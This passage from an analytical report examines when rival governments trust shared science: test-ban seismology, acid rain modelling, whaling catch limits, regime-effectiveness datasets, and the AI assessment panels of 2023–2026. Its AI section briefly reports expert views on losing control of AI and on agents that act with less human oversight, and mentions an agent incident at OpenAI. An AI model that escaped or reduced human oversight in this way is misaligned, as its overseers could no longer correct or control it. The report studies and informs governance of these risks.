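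Romania was the only member of the Soviet-led alliance at the first session, but the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and others had joined by the following year. India and Pakistan also took part, and Conference on Disarmament records from around the time of the second trial list experts from Iran as well as from the two superpowers. The group met for about four weeks a year and had only two chairmen in two decades, both Swedish. Dahlman, the second, thinks this continuity mattered, since chairs in international bodies normally rotate.

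In 1978 the group proposed a network of more than 50 stations, a data exchange system, and international centres to process the data. Stations would routinely send brief measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal, and supply full recordings on request. Every participant would have access to all the data. The group then tested and improved the design in three worldwide trials.

| Trial | Participation | Data exchanged | Where scientists processed the data |
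|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Brief measurements, mostly over the WMO's weather network | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | Similar | Measurements and full digital recordings | The same three cities and Canberra |
| 1995 to 2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous data from primary stations, recordings on request from the others | One centre near Washington |

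The trials dealt mainly with natural earthquakes, so no government risked being accused of anything. Scientists in Moscow and Washington also processed reports from the same network, and each side could therefore compare the other's results with its own. By 1995 participants were content with a single centre in the United States. The Cold War had ended by then, so better relations probably contributed as much to the change as twenty years of working together.

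Few expert bodies have shaped a treaty's text as directly as this group. The seismic network in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty follows the group's 1978 design and has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. Negotiators used it as a model for the treaty's other networks, which detect sound waves in the air and the sea and sample the air for radioactive particles. The software from the third trial moved to the new headquarters in Vienna, and many of the group's members later worked there or served as delegates.

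The group did not bring about the negotiations. It had existed for more than 17 years when they began in 1994, and the end of the Cold War explains the timing better. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), from a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, credits the group with keeping the idea of a full ban alive when governments had little interest in one. When governments later wanted a treaty, they had a tested monitoring system ready.

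That system has not persuaded every government to accept the ban. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and some opponents still argued that a country could hide small tests. The treaty cannot enter into force until certain named states ratify it, including the United States and China, which have not. NTI, an American research group on nuclear threats, describes the body in Vienna as still officially a preparatory commission, though its stations already operate.

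### Instruments on each other's territory

A narrower dispute shows why each side wanted its own instruments near the other's explosions. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding that. American analysts had to infer Soviet yields from seismic magnitudes, but the rock under Kazakhstan transmits waves much better than the rock under Nevada. The relations that Richards and Zavales quote for the two sites show how large an error this could cause:

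magnitude of a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan = 4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 = 6.08

yield that the Nevada relation gives for 6.08 = 10^((6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81) = about 470 kilotons

An analyst who applied the Nevada relation would therefore mistake a legal test for one at three times the limit. American analysts corrected for this error but disagreed about how large the correction should be, and scientists did not publish the relation for the Soviet site until 1992. The surest way to determine the correction was to measure an explosion of known size at the Soviet site.

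Private scientists acted before governments did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which later sued over methyl bromide, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC wanted to show that verification need not stand in the way of a ban. University researchers from California, Nevada and Colorado set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July (*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). The Soviet Union had suspended testing at the time, so the station had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record.

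Vladimir Keilis-Borok, who had been a member of the Soviet delegation at the failed talks of 1959, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that no foreigner had previously been allowed within 100 kilometres of the site. He doubted that Soviet scientists would make the return visit to Nevada, because his government did not want to appear to condone American testing. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists together set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test how well the stations detected them.

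The two governments went further in 1988. Soviet specialists took their equipment to Nevada and measured an American explosion in August, and American specialists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan a month later. The teams exchanged rock samples from hundreds of metres down, which both countries had until recently treated as secret. In 1990 the governments signed new verification rules for the 150-kiloton treaty, and it finally came into force.

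*The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes unreliable monitoring as both a reason for mutual distrust and a pretext for delay. Better measurements can remove a reason for distrust, but a government that wants to delay can usually find another pretext. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted an agreement, and without his support the American researchers would not have got near the test site in Kazakhstan.

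### Acid rain

Sulphur dioxide from power stations can travel for hundreds of miles before it falls as acid rain, which damages lakes and forests. In Europe it blew both ways between NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. In 1979 governments from East and West signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, in which they promised to cooperate but set no limits on emissions.

The member states of the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution already had a shared monitoring network. They ran sampling stations by common methods, and modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow combined the measurements with weather data and emission figures to produce a table of how much of each country's pollution landed in every other country (AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*). Because the stations measured the pollution that fell, a government could not hide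 a large part of its emissions just by leaving it out of its reports.

The first sulphur limits, agreed in 1985, did not use this detail. They required every member to cut its emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. The Soviet Union accepted, and could comply by reducing only the sulphur that drifted west. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

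A different approach came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which scientific academies from both alliances had founded near Vienna in 1972. Its researchers built a computer model called RAINS that linked energy use, emissions, the cost of reducing them, how sulphur moved through the air and the damage it did on the ground. *The RAINS Model of Acidification* has a July 1989 foreword with the names of the Dutch and Polish environment ministers, whose countries belonged to opposite alliances.

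The negotiators of the next sulphur protocol used the model with maps of critical loads. AirClim, a Swedish campaign group, defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long run. The loads vary with the soil, since chalky ground neutralises acid and thin soil on granite does not. In many places, deposition was so far above the critical load that governments could not hope to bring it down to that level soon, and they aimed to close part of the gap instead.

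Suppose a forest has a critical load of 10 units of sulphur a year and receives 40. Closing 60 percent of the 30-unit gap means reducing deposition by 18 units, to 22. Countries A and B each emit 100 units. A is upwind, and 35 percent of its sulphur lands on the forest, compared with 5 percent of B's. In both countries, the first 50 units of cuts cost 1 each, and each further unit costs 10.

Lowering deposition on the forest by one unit costs 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.9 with A's cheap cuts, 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 with B's cheap cuts, and 10 ÷ 0.35 = 28.6 with A's expensive cuts. The model uses the cheapest options first. A makes all 50 of its cheap cuts, which lowers deposition by 17.5, and B cuts 10 units, which lowers it by the remaining 0.5.

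| Share of the gap closed | A's target | B's target | Total cost | Equal cuts with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% cut | 10% cut | 60 | 45% each, at a cost of 90 |
| 80% | 61% cut | 50% cut | 214 | 60% each, at a cost of 300 |

Governments must choose how much of the gap to close, because the model cannot determine that. The unequal targets then follow from geography and cost. In 1997, for example, the European Commission chose to close 50 percent of the gap in its own acid rain strategy because it thought closing it completely would be impossible for the foreseeable future, according to CONCAWE, the European oil industry's environmental research body.

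The 1994 protocol required Germany to cut its sulphur emissions by 83 percent from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain by 35 percent. Britain, whose emissions blew over Scandinavia, accepted a cut of 80 percent but had until 2010 to make it, so bargaining still influenced the final figures. Britain and Poland had rejected the earlier flat cut of 30 percent, but both signed the 1994 protocol.

IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* states that negotiators used the model extensively. Elsewhere IIASA claims that its method for sharing out cuts at the lowest cost became a guiding rationale of the talks. IIASA has an interest in saying so, but AirClim also gives the maps an important role. Neither account shows that emissions fell because of the model. British power companies were already switching from coal to gas, and heavy industry in Eastern Europe was collapsing, so some governments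 had agreed to cuts that would have happened anyway.

The case also conflicts with Na and Shin's argument that states find it harder to agree once they know who will gain. Governments had country-by-country figures, yet the agreement became more demanding. One likely reason is that nearly every country both sent sulphur abroad and received it, so most had something to gain from others' cuts.

### Whaling: agreement on the science and none on the policy

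In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the mid-1980s. One reason governments gave was that scientists could not calculate safe catches from the uncertain data they had. The commission asked its scientific committee, which included researchers from whaling and anti-whaling countries, to find a better way to calculate them.

The committee spent eight years on the problem. Hammond and Donovan (2024), in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*, explain that the resulting method explicitly accounts for scientific uncertainty. It calculates a catch limit from past catches and surveys of whale numbers, setting a lower limit when the survey is less certain. The committee tested the method on simulated whale populations, including cases with wrong data, before anyone applied it to a real one. The commission had already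 decided that it wanted to protect depleted stocks, keep catches stable and allow the highest catch that could continue indefinitely.

The International Whaling Commission accepted the draft specification of a method for setting catch limits in 1992, according to its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994). At the next yearly meeting it declined to adopt the finished method, although its committee of about 100 scientists had backed it unanimously. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, complaining that governments had treated the committee's advice "with contempt", The Independent reported. Governments adopted the method in 1994 but said they would not use it until they had also agreed on inspectors and observers. They never agreed, and the commission has not used the method to set a commercial catch limit.

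Some obstacles were practical, since a catch limit does little if whalers can exceed it undetected. But governments also disagreed about whether whales could be killed humanely, and some opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were. A letter in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* replied to Hammond that a minority of whaling countries should not expect to dominate the commission, and that nobody outside the committee had yet confirmed its simulations. The point about outside checking was reasonable, but confirmation would not have changed the minds of governments that objected to whaling itself.

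Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection to the International Whaling Commission's ban, and Japan left the commission in 2019. Both have said that they base their catch limits on the procedure developed by the commission's Scientific Committee. They trusted the scientists' method and used it without an international agreement.

### What made rivals accept shared findings

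These cases suggest five conditions for trust. The table shows how each case rates on them and lists two outcomes, because governments can ignore a finding that experts agree on.

| | Test-ban talks, 1958–59 | Group of Scientific Experts | Instruments at test sites | Acid rain, 1994 | Whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's own experts take part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each side can check the data | Barely | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
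| Narrow technical mandate | On paper | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Methods agreed before results | Instruments only | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Neither side bound to lose by the outcome | No | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Experts agreed | In 1958, not in 1959 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments used the result | Partly, in 1963 | Yes, after 18 years | Yes, in 1990 | Yes | No |

In 1959 and in the whaling commission, governments did not always accept the findings even though both sides had their own experts involved. Their involvement may still be necessary for acceptance. Keilis-Borok and his colleagues could hardly have vouched for American instruments in Kazakhstan if they had not helped to run them. But all of these cases included national experts, so they cannot show what happens without them.

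Whether experts agree seems to depend partly on whether they settle their methods early. The whaling committee chose its method by testing it on simulated whale populations, before anyone knew what catch it would allow in a particular sea. In 1958 the scientists specified seismographs but did not say which readings to count, how to calculate a magnitude, or what to do if better data arrived. An agreed procedure for revising the estimates might have made the Hardtack results look like an ordinary update instead of a breach of faith. Each government would still have been tempted to choose the reading that favoured it, because every added earthquake strengthened the American case for inspections that the Soviet government regarded as spying.

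Data that each side could check also mattered. In early 1959 all the useful seismic evidence came from American explosions on American soil, so the Soviet government could treat it as a negotiating move. In the exchanges of 1988, both governments made their own measurements.

A narrow mandate helped the Group of Scientific Experts survive periods when its governments were barely speaking, but the acid rain case suggests that such a mandate is not essential. The RAINS researchers dealt with costs and national targets, which are highly political subjects. Governments may have accepted this because they chose the overall goal themselves and because the negotiators all faced the same environmental problem.

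How governments respond to a finding seems to depend on whether one side is bound to lose from it. A country that opposes all whaling gains nothing from a reliable way to calculate catches, because any number above zero is a defeat. Washington and Moscow, however, could each join the Group of Scientific Experts without promising to sign a nuclear test ban, and the group's results favoured neither of them. The HFC-23 dispute also fits this pattern, because better measurements can only embarrass the governments whose reports are wrong.

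Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and anyone rating them already knows how they ended. Political relations also explain much of what happened. The 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the 1988 exchanges and the 1996 treaty followed changes in Moscow. Some of the conditions, such as access to each other's test sites, may therefore be signs of trust as much as causes of it.

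Attempts to repeat the Group of Scientific Experts in other fields have to work with different evidence. Seismic waves cross borders, so a state can gather much of the evidence it needs from home. In 2017 VERTIC asked 33 researchers, diplomats and officials in Vienna and Pretoria about creating a similar group for verifying nuclear disarmament. They wanted it to include experts from states with and without nuclear weapons, and to have a mandate from the UN General Assembly to give it legitimacy. But the group would have to study warheads, materials and factories that governments keep secret, so states would first have to agree how much of that evidence rival experts could see.

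## Comparisons across many treaties

The test-ban, acid rain and whaling cases suggest conditions for trust, but they are only a few cases, and their outcomes were already known when they were studied. Political scientists have tried to reduce this weakness by rating many treaties on the same scales and looking for patterns. They usually study regimes, which are the rules, norms and procedures that states develop around a common concern, normally with a treaty at the centre. Their results suggest that regimes achieve more when governments understand the problem well, but the ratings do not show whether a panel was responsible for that understanding.

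### Two datasets

*Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (Miles, Underdal and colleagues, 2002) compared 14 regimes in a study known as the Oslo-Seattle Project. Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn built a larger collection, the International Regimes Database, and analysed it in a 2006 book. Members of both teams then ran similar tests on the two sets of data in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011).

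| | Oslo-Seattle Project | International Regimes Database |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 14, including two outside the environment | 23 |
| Cases, after splitting regimes into parts and periods | 44, of which 37 were usable | 92, with 172 sets of ratings because two experts rated 80 of them |
| Variables | 33 | More than 200 |
| Who gave the ratings | The team that wrote the case studies | Experts, usually one with a political science view and one with a legal view |
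| How they rated effectiveness | Change in behaviour compared with a world without the regime, and how close the result came to the best possible one | Compliance, goals met and change in the problem over a period, with a separate rating of the regime's part in each |
| How they rated knowledge | How well understood the problem was, and how far the regime improved that | The same |

The Oslo-Seattle team defined the best possible result as the point at which no country could gain more without another losing. By that standard, a regime can change behaviour greatly and still score badly on solving the problem. Experts for the database only had to compare the start and end of a period, so the same regime could score higher there.

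### How closely knowledge and success go together

Both teams expected poor understanding of a problem and conflict between countries' interests, which they called malignancy, to make the problem hard to solve. They also rated whether the balance of power favoured the "pushers", the states that wanted action, or the "laggards". Breitmeier and colleagues estimated how uncertainty about a problem affected success while holding constant malignancy, the voting rule and the balance of power.

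Their estimates are easier to read as probabilities. If a regime has an even chance of success and uncertainty about its problem rises by one step on a scale of no more than three, the estimates imply the following chances of success.

| Outcome | Cases | New chance of success | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle: large change in behaviour | 35 | 16% | 3% to 55% |
| Oslo-Seattle: problem largely solved | 31 | 34% | 7% to 76% |
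| Database: regime helped bring about compliance | 69 | 12% | 4% to 33% |
| Database: regime helped reduce the problem | 89 | 40% | 21% to 63% |

States were clearly less likely to comply with rules about problems they understood poorly. The link between understanding a problem and solving it was weaker in both datasets and could be due to chance. Governments may comply with rules that are too weak to solve the problem, as they would have if they had kept the ozone treaty's original 50 percent cut.

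Uncertainty reduced effectiveness most when states' interests also conflicted. The Oslo-Seattle team found that conflicting interests, which it called malignancy, were not critical alone but sharply reduced effectiveness when combined with uncertainty. In its data, a capable regime facing a benign and fairly well understood problem had odds of 19 to 1 of improving behaviour significantly, while a weak regime facing a malign and poorly understood problem had odds of 1 to 8. The two cases differ in capacity and malignancy as well as knowledge, so only part of the gap is due to knowledge.

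Breitmeier and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions that went with success. In the database, every combination they found that led to high compliance or an improving problem included a good understanding of the problem. In the Oslo-Seattle data, all but one of the successful combinations did. None consisted of good understanding alone, and many combinations led to failure even when governments understood the problem well. Some combinations rest on very few cases, but the pattern fits the climate treaties, which failed to cut emissions for reasons other than ignorance.

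Results for the balance of power were less consistent. In the Oslo-Seattle data, power and knowledge were about equally correlated with changes in behaviour, averaging 0.40 and 0.36 after controlling for the other factors one at a time. In the database, the same calculation gave a slightly negative correlation between the pushers' power and compliance. Much of the difference disappeared when Breitmeier and colleagues separated the cases by how far interests conflicted. The correlation between the pushers' power and compliance was 0.53 where interests conflicted most and −0.14 where they largely agreed. A panel's report may therefore need powerful supporters mainly when other governments stand to lose from acting on it.

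The variable closest to a panel's work is how far a regime improved knowledge, and the two datasets give different results for it. In 27 Oslo-Seattle cases, each step up on the knowledge scale raised the odds of a large change in behaviour about eightfold. In the database, the link with compliance was too weak to distinguish from chance once the researchers accounted for the depth of the rules and the balance of power, and the link with change in the problem was almost exactly zero.

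Regimes in both datasets were better at improving knowledge than at solving problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Oslo-Seattle regimes averaged 0.82 for improving knowledge and 0.46 for solving problems. Those in the database averaged 0.78 for improving knowledge and 0.63 for change in the problem. Since most regimes improve knowledge, an AI panel's success in improving governments' understanding would not be strong evidence that it would also change what governments do.

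### Easy problems can attract both good science and strong treaties

Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, argued that the nature of a problem influences both the institution that governments design and the outcomes that researchers use to judge that institution. Researchers who ignore this can credit an institution with success that came from the problem being easy to solve.

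Suppose there are 100 treaties, half about easy problems and half about hard ones. Easy problems usually have good science, perhaps because measurements are cheap and no industry disputes them. They also usually have strong treaties, because action costs little. In this example, treaties with good science tend to be stronger even though the science has no effect on their strength.

| | Treaties | Strong treaties | Share strong |
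|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, good science | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Easy problem, poor science | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Hard problem, good science | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Hard problem, poor science | 40 | 8 | 20% |

A researcher who looks only at the quality of the science and the strength of the treaty will find that 68 percent of treaties with good science are strong (34 of 50), compared with 32 percent of those with poor science (16 of 50). Good science appears to double the chance of a strong treaty, but this false effect disappears when the researcher compares easy problems only with easy ones and hard problems only with hard ones.

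Both teams corrected for this by rating how malign each problem was, but the correction works only if the ratings are accurate. If coders put one treaty in five into the wrong group, then among the problems they call easy, 76 percent of treaties with good science are strong, compared with 50 percent of those with poor science. The correction has cut the false gap from 36 points to 26, but the researcher might believe it has removed the effect of problem type.

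The ratings seem to contain errors of this size, at least for power. Breitmeier and colleagues compared ratings of regimes that different people had coded for the two datasets. They found no systematic difference in how malign the coders rated the problems. But when the coders disagreed about power, the database's experts gave the pushers the stronger position about 70 percent of the time.

Coders also rated the causes of each regime's success when they already knew whether it had succeeded. An expert who knows that the ozone treaty worked may remember its science as clearer, and its problem as easier, than they seemed in 1987. The Oslo-Seattle team took its ratings from case studies it had written itself, so misinterpreting a case could affect its ratings of both the causes and the outcome.

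The database's 172 sets of ratings also come from just 23 regimes, so they are not all independent. The ozone regime before and after a major change counts as two cases, though many of the same people and companies were involved in both, and two experts' views of the same case are often counted separately. A statistical test that treats all the ratings as independent will make its results look more certain than they are. With dozens of variables to choose from, some will also appear to matter by chance.

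Some of these problems can make science look less important than it is. Governments may spend more on research when an issue is hard to resolve, either because they need the answer or because research postpones a decision. Climate change has had far more research than most issues with stronger treaties. If that pattern is common, a simple comparison would understate what science contributes. Random coding errors can also hide a real effect.

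Breitmeier and colleagues followed the same regimes over time, which removes some of the differences between problems. Their model, which combined the features of the problem with the regime's rules or level of collaboration, predicted most of the increases in compliance and behavioural change but none of the declines. The statistics therefore offer little help in judging whether a panel could keep an agreement from unravelling.

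In a 2011 review of this research, Young described his conclusion as "cautious optimism", which is reasonable for the claim that regimes can change behaviour. The evidence that scientific knowledge helps is weaker but still useful, since two teams found a similar pattern in different cases. Neither team's data can show how much of the benefit came from a standing panel.

### Comparisons of advisory bodies

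Researchers who compare a few advisory bodies closely can examine what the panels did but cannot use statistics. In 2000 Steinar Andresen and colleagues published a book on science and politics in the whaling, climate, ozone, North Sea and acid rain regimes. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) covers the same five regimes and adds biodiversity.

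A comparison of several treaties found that scientists had the most influence in getting a problem onto the political agenda. Even at that stage, they usually needed help from campaigners, international organisations or powerful states. Scientists played only a minimal role in starting the North Sea regime. Companies were dumping toxic waste there in the late 1960s, and press reports angered the public, which led governments to set up the regime in 1972.

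Scientists' influence over later decisions depended mostly on how strongly governments' interests conflicted. Andresen and colleagues concluded that the design of an advisory committee can make a difference but is "seldom decisive". Their clearest example of expert agreement that led to little is biodiversity. Scientists largely agree on how serious the loss of species is, but the loss has accelerated since governments signed a treaty to stop it.

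The two regional regimes did better than most of the global ones, and governments followed scientific advice more closely over time. Fewer and more similar countries took part, which may explain the difference regardless of how the regimes organised their science. Britain at first called the evidence on both acid rain and North Sea pollution inconclusive. Agreement among scientists grew before the two regimes became more effective, and Andresen and colleagues think this probably contributed, but they could not separate its effect from the other changes of those years.

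Their study also shows how much a rating depends on the goal the researcher chooses. The whaling commission has been highly effective if the goal is to end commercial whaling, but it has failed if the goal is an orderly whaling industry that follows scientific advice. Governments disagree about which goal is right, so a researcher who has to give the commission a single effectiveness score must take a side.

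The Global Environmental Assessments project compared assessments instead of treaties. Its researchers wanted to know why some assessments seemed to have considerable influence and others very little (Clark, Mitchell and Cash 2006, *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*). They studied assessments on subjects from climate to water management, and followed some to the local officials who might use them. They initially defined influence as leading governments or others to adopt policies and behaviour they would not otherwise have adopted. This is a more demanding test than counting how often officials cite a report.

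The project's explanation is that people respond to an assessment only if they find it salient, credible and legitimate, the three qualities that Cash and colleagues described. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in *Information as Influence* that an assessment has to reach a threshold on each quality. This helps explain why most assessments have little effect. If an assessment had a 60 percent chance of reaching each threshold, and the three chances were independent, it would reach all three only 22 percent of the time. The real figure would differ if reaching one threshold changed the chance of reaching another.

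Clark and colleagues also note that many scholars of international relations expect governments to distrust information from abroad, because they assume that other states produce it to gain an advantage. The project's researchers looked for ways to reduce this distrust in the rules about who takes part in an assessment, how it frames the problem and what it covers.

The project's cases have the same weakness as the coded datasets, because the researchers looked for explanations of influence after seeing which assessments had it. But they also included assessments with little influence, which histories of the ozone treaty alone cannot do. The 12 assessments that Clark and colleagues list from around the early 2000s cover subjects such as forests, drylands and fresh water. None had a scheduled link to binding limits, as the ozone panels did, so their limited influence may be better evidence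 about ordinary assessments than about panels that serve a treaty.

### Judging a panel by whether governments sign

The number of treaties signed after a panel's reports is probably a misleading measure of its success, because many treaties do not achieve what they were meant to. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collected 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

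Some findings suggest that signing a treaty can hide inaction. The studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child linked it to more child labour and worse human rights practices. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because breaking them has few consequences. The review also found larger effects when studies measured them from signing than from ratification or entry into force. The review suggests that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments, but governments may also sign when they are already changing their behaviour.

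The review found that, outside trade and finance, penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature that seemed to improve results, while measures for transparency, oversight and complaints did not. Scientific panels mainly provide information, so this is discouraging for anyone who expects their monitoring to be enough. The review did not test whether treaties with scientific panels do better than those without them.

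The environmental result is much less certain than the title implies. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that only five of the treaties in the analysis were environmental, and only two of those had enforcement measures. Another 20 covered trade and finance, and 28 covered other subjects. Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which compares an estimated effect with its margin of error. A small effect in a large study and a large effect in a small study can have the same Z-statistic, so the average Z-statistic does not show how much pollution a treaty prevented.

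Even for a single treaty, findings about its effect depend on how researchers estimate what would have happened without it. For the 1985 sulphur protocol, estimates range from no effect to emissions 22 percent lower after ten years in the countries that ratified it.

Counting signatures would also miss some of what a panel achieves. Most of the ozone treaty's faster phase-outs were adjustments, which needed no new signature, and DuPont decided to stop making CFCs after a scientific report. Yet the count would include the Kyoto Protocol among the climate panel's achievements, though the United States never ratified it.

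Counting meetings and decisions would be no better. In a 2025 commentary in *Nature*, written after talks on a plastics treaty had failed for a second time, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater wrote that environmental treaties suffer from "institutional paralysis", with many meetings and decisions but little impact (Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*). They describe the same gap between official activity and results that the Oslo-Seattle ratings show, though their argument is not a statistical test.

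A better way to judge a panel is to compare changes in the activity it studies with a careful estimate of what governments and companies would otherwise have done. This is difficult for a treaty in force and harder for a panel whose treaty does not yet exist. For a new panel, researchers could record each government's position and plans before a report appears, and rate the difficulty of the problem before anyone knows the outcome. They could then check whether the positions and plans change in ways that match the report's findings.

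## AI assessments in operation, 2023 to 2026

No treaty limits the development of advanced AI, but two expert bodies already assess it for governments. The older one writes the International AI Safety Report, which was commissioned at a summit in 2023. The other, the UN's panel, first met in March 2026. Researchers can follow both as they work and record what governments want before each report comes out, which is hard to reconstruct for the ozone panels more than thirty years later.

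### The International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the participating countries agreed to support an expert review of the science of advanced AI. The British government commissioned the review and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, to chair it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides the secretariat. No treaty or UN resolution mandates the resulting series of reports, which depends on Britain and on other governments' willingness to keep taking part.

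Bengio and a small team of writers draft the report, and about 100 experts contribute to each full edition. Each participating government names one representative to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Companies and research groups have also commented, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Royal Society and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology company. The experts have full discretion over the content, so a government's representative can object to a sentence but cannot block it, and a government that dislikes the result can only withhold its support.

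An interim report came out in May 2024, just before a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. Bengio's team then found that a yearly report could not keep up with the field, so it published two shorter "key updates", on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards that November. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in New Delhi.

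Thirty countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, named advisers for the 2025 edition, as did the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The number of countries fell to 29 for the 2026 edition because the United States declined to back it, as Bengio confirmed to TIME. The Biden administration had chosen the earlier American adviser, and the 2025 edition appeared nine days after President Trump took office, so the change of government is a better explanation for the US decision than anything in the report. China, one of the two countries that build nearly all the leading models, still supports the series.

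In 2025 the International AI Safety Report described expert opinion on whether people could lose control of AI as varying "greatly". According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Bengio said then that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could not yet do the long-term planning that loss of control would require.

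The 2026 edition still judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but it found them improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a 20 February session at which Bengio highlighted that, unlike a year earlier, agents could run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which reduced human oversight. Five months later, an incident at OpenAI involved agents of this kind.

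### The UN panel's mandate and members

The idea for a UN panel came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. After nearly a year of looking for gaps in international discussions of AI, the body concluded that those discussions needed a shared factual basis (Minkara, 2026). The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution also created a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

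The panel must publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can issue briefs on particular subjects when it thinks them necessary. It elects one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution restricts the panel to non-military uses of AI. This probably made agreement easier, but it excludes the uses that rival governments may fear most, and military and civilian systems can use the same models. In its first report, the panel treated chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate wherever the military was involved.

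Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, considering expertise, gender and region, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. More than 2,600 people applied. UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates.

About half of the members come from developing countries, compared with 9 percent at the ozone science panel's review meeting. Eight members come from Africa. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger* warned that the cap on members per country could exclude world-class experts. The cap is looser than it looks, because it doesn't apply to the country where a member works. Silvio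 Savarese, listed under Italy, is chief scientist at the American company Salesforce, and Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

That looseness also weakens the panel. During the Cold War, national experts helped rival governments accept findings partly because those governments had sent them. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. This rule protects their independence, but Iran's government has little reason to treat a professor in Pittsburgh as its own expert, and the US government did not choose the panel's two American members.

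Washington opposed the whole list. In February 2026 it forced a vote on the appointments, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations record. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. The representative of Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been held. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members and said it would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

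A more open selection process might have answered the first objection, but probably not the second, which would apply to any UN panel with Chinese and Russian members. The resolution does not let the panel make or recommend rules, so governments cede no authority to it.

### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The members began their three-year term on 12 February and first met in March. They met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel controls its text, as the ozone panels do. Governments do not approve it, and the drafting staff, from the UN's university, answer to the panel on content. The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Wider consultation with outside experts was to follow publication.

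The International AI Safety Report's main argument is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they wait for good evidence about a risk, it may arrive too late to act on, and if they act early they may act wrongly. Companies also hold much of the evidence. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some developers hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but they set the threshold themselves and nobody outside the company verifies it.

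The panel said it could not determine whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains across an economy, or how far AI raises the risk that a small group could start a pandemic. It counted more than 40 kinds of governance measures, from company policies to laws, and found little evidence about which work.

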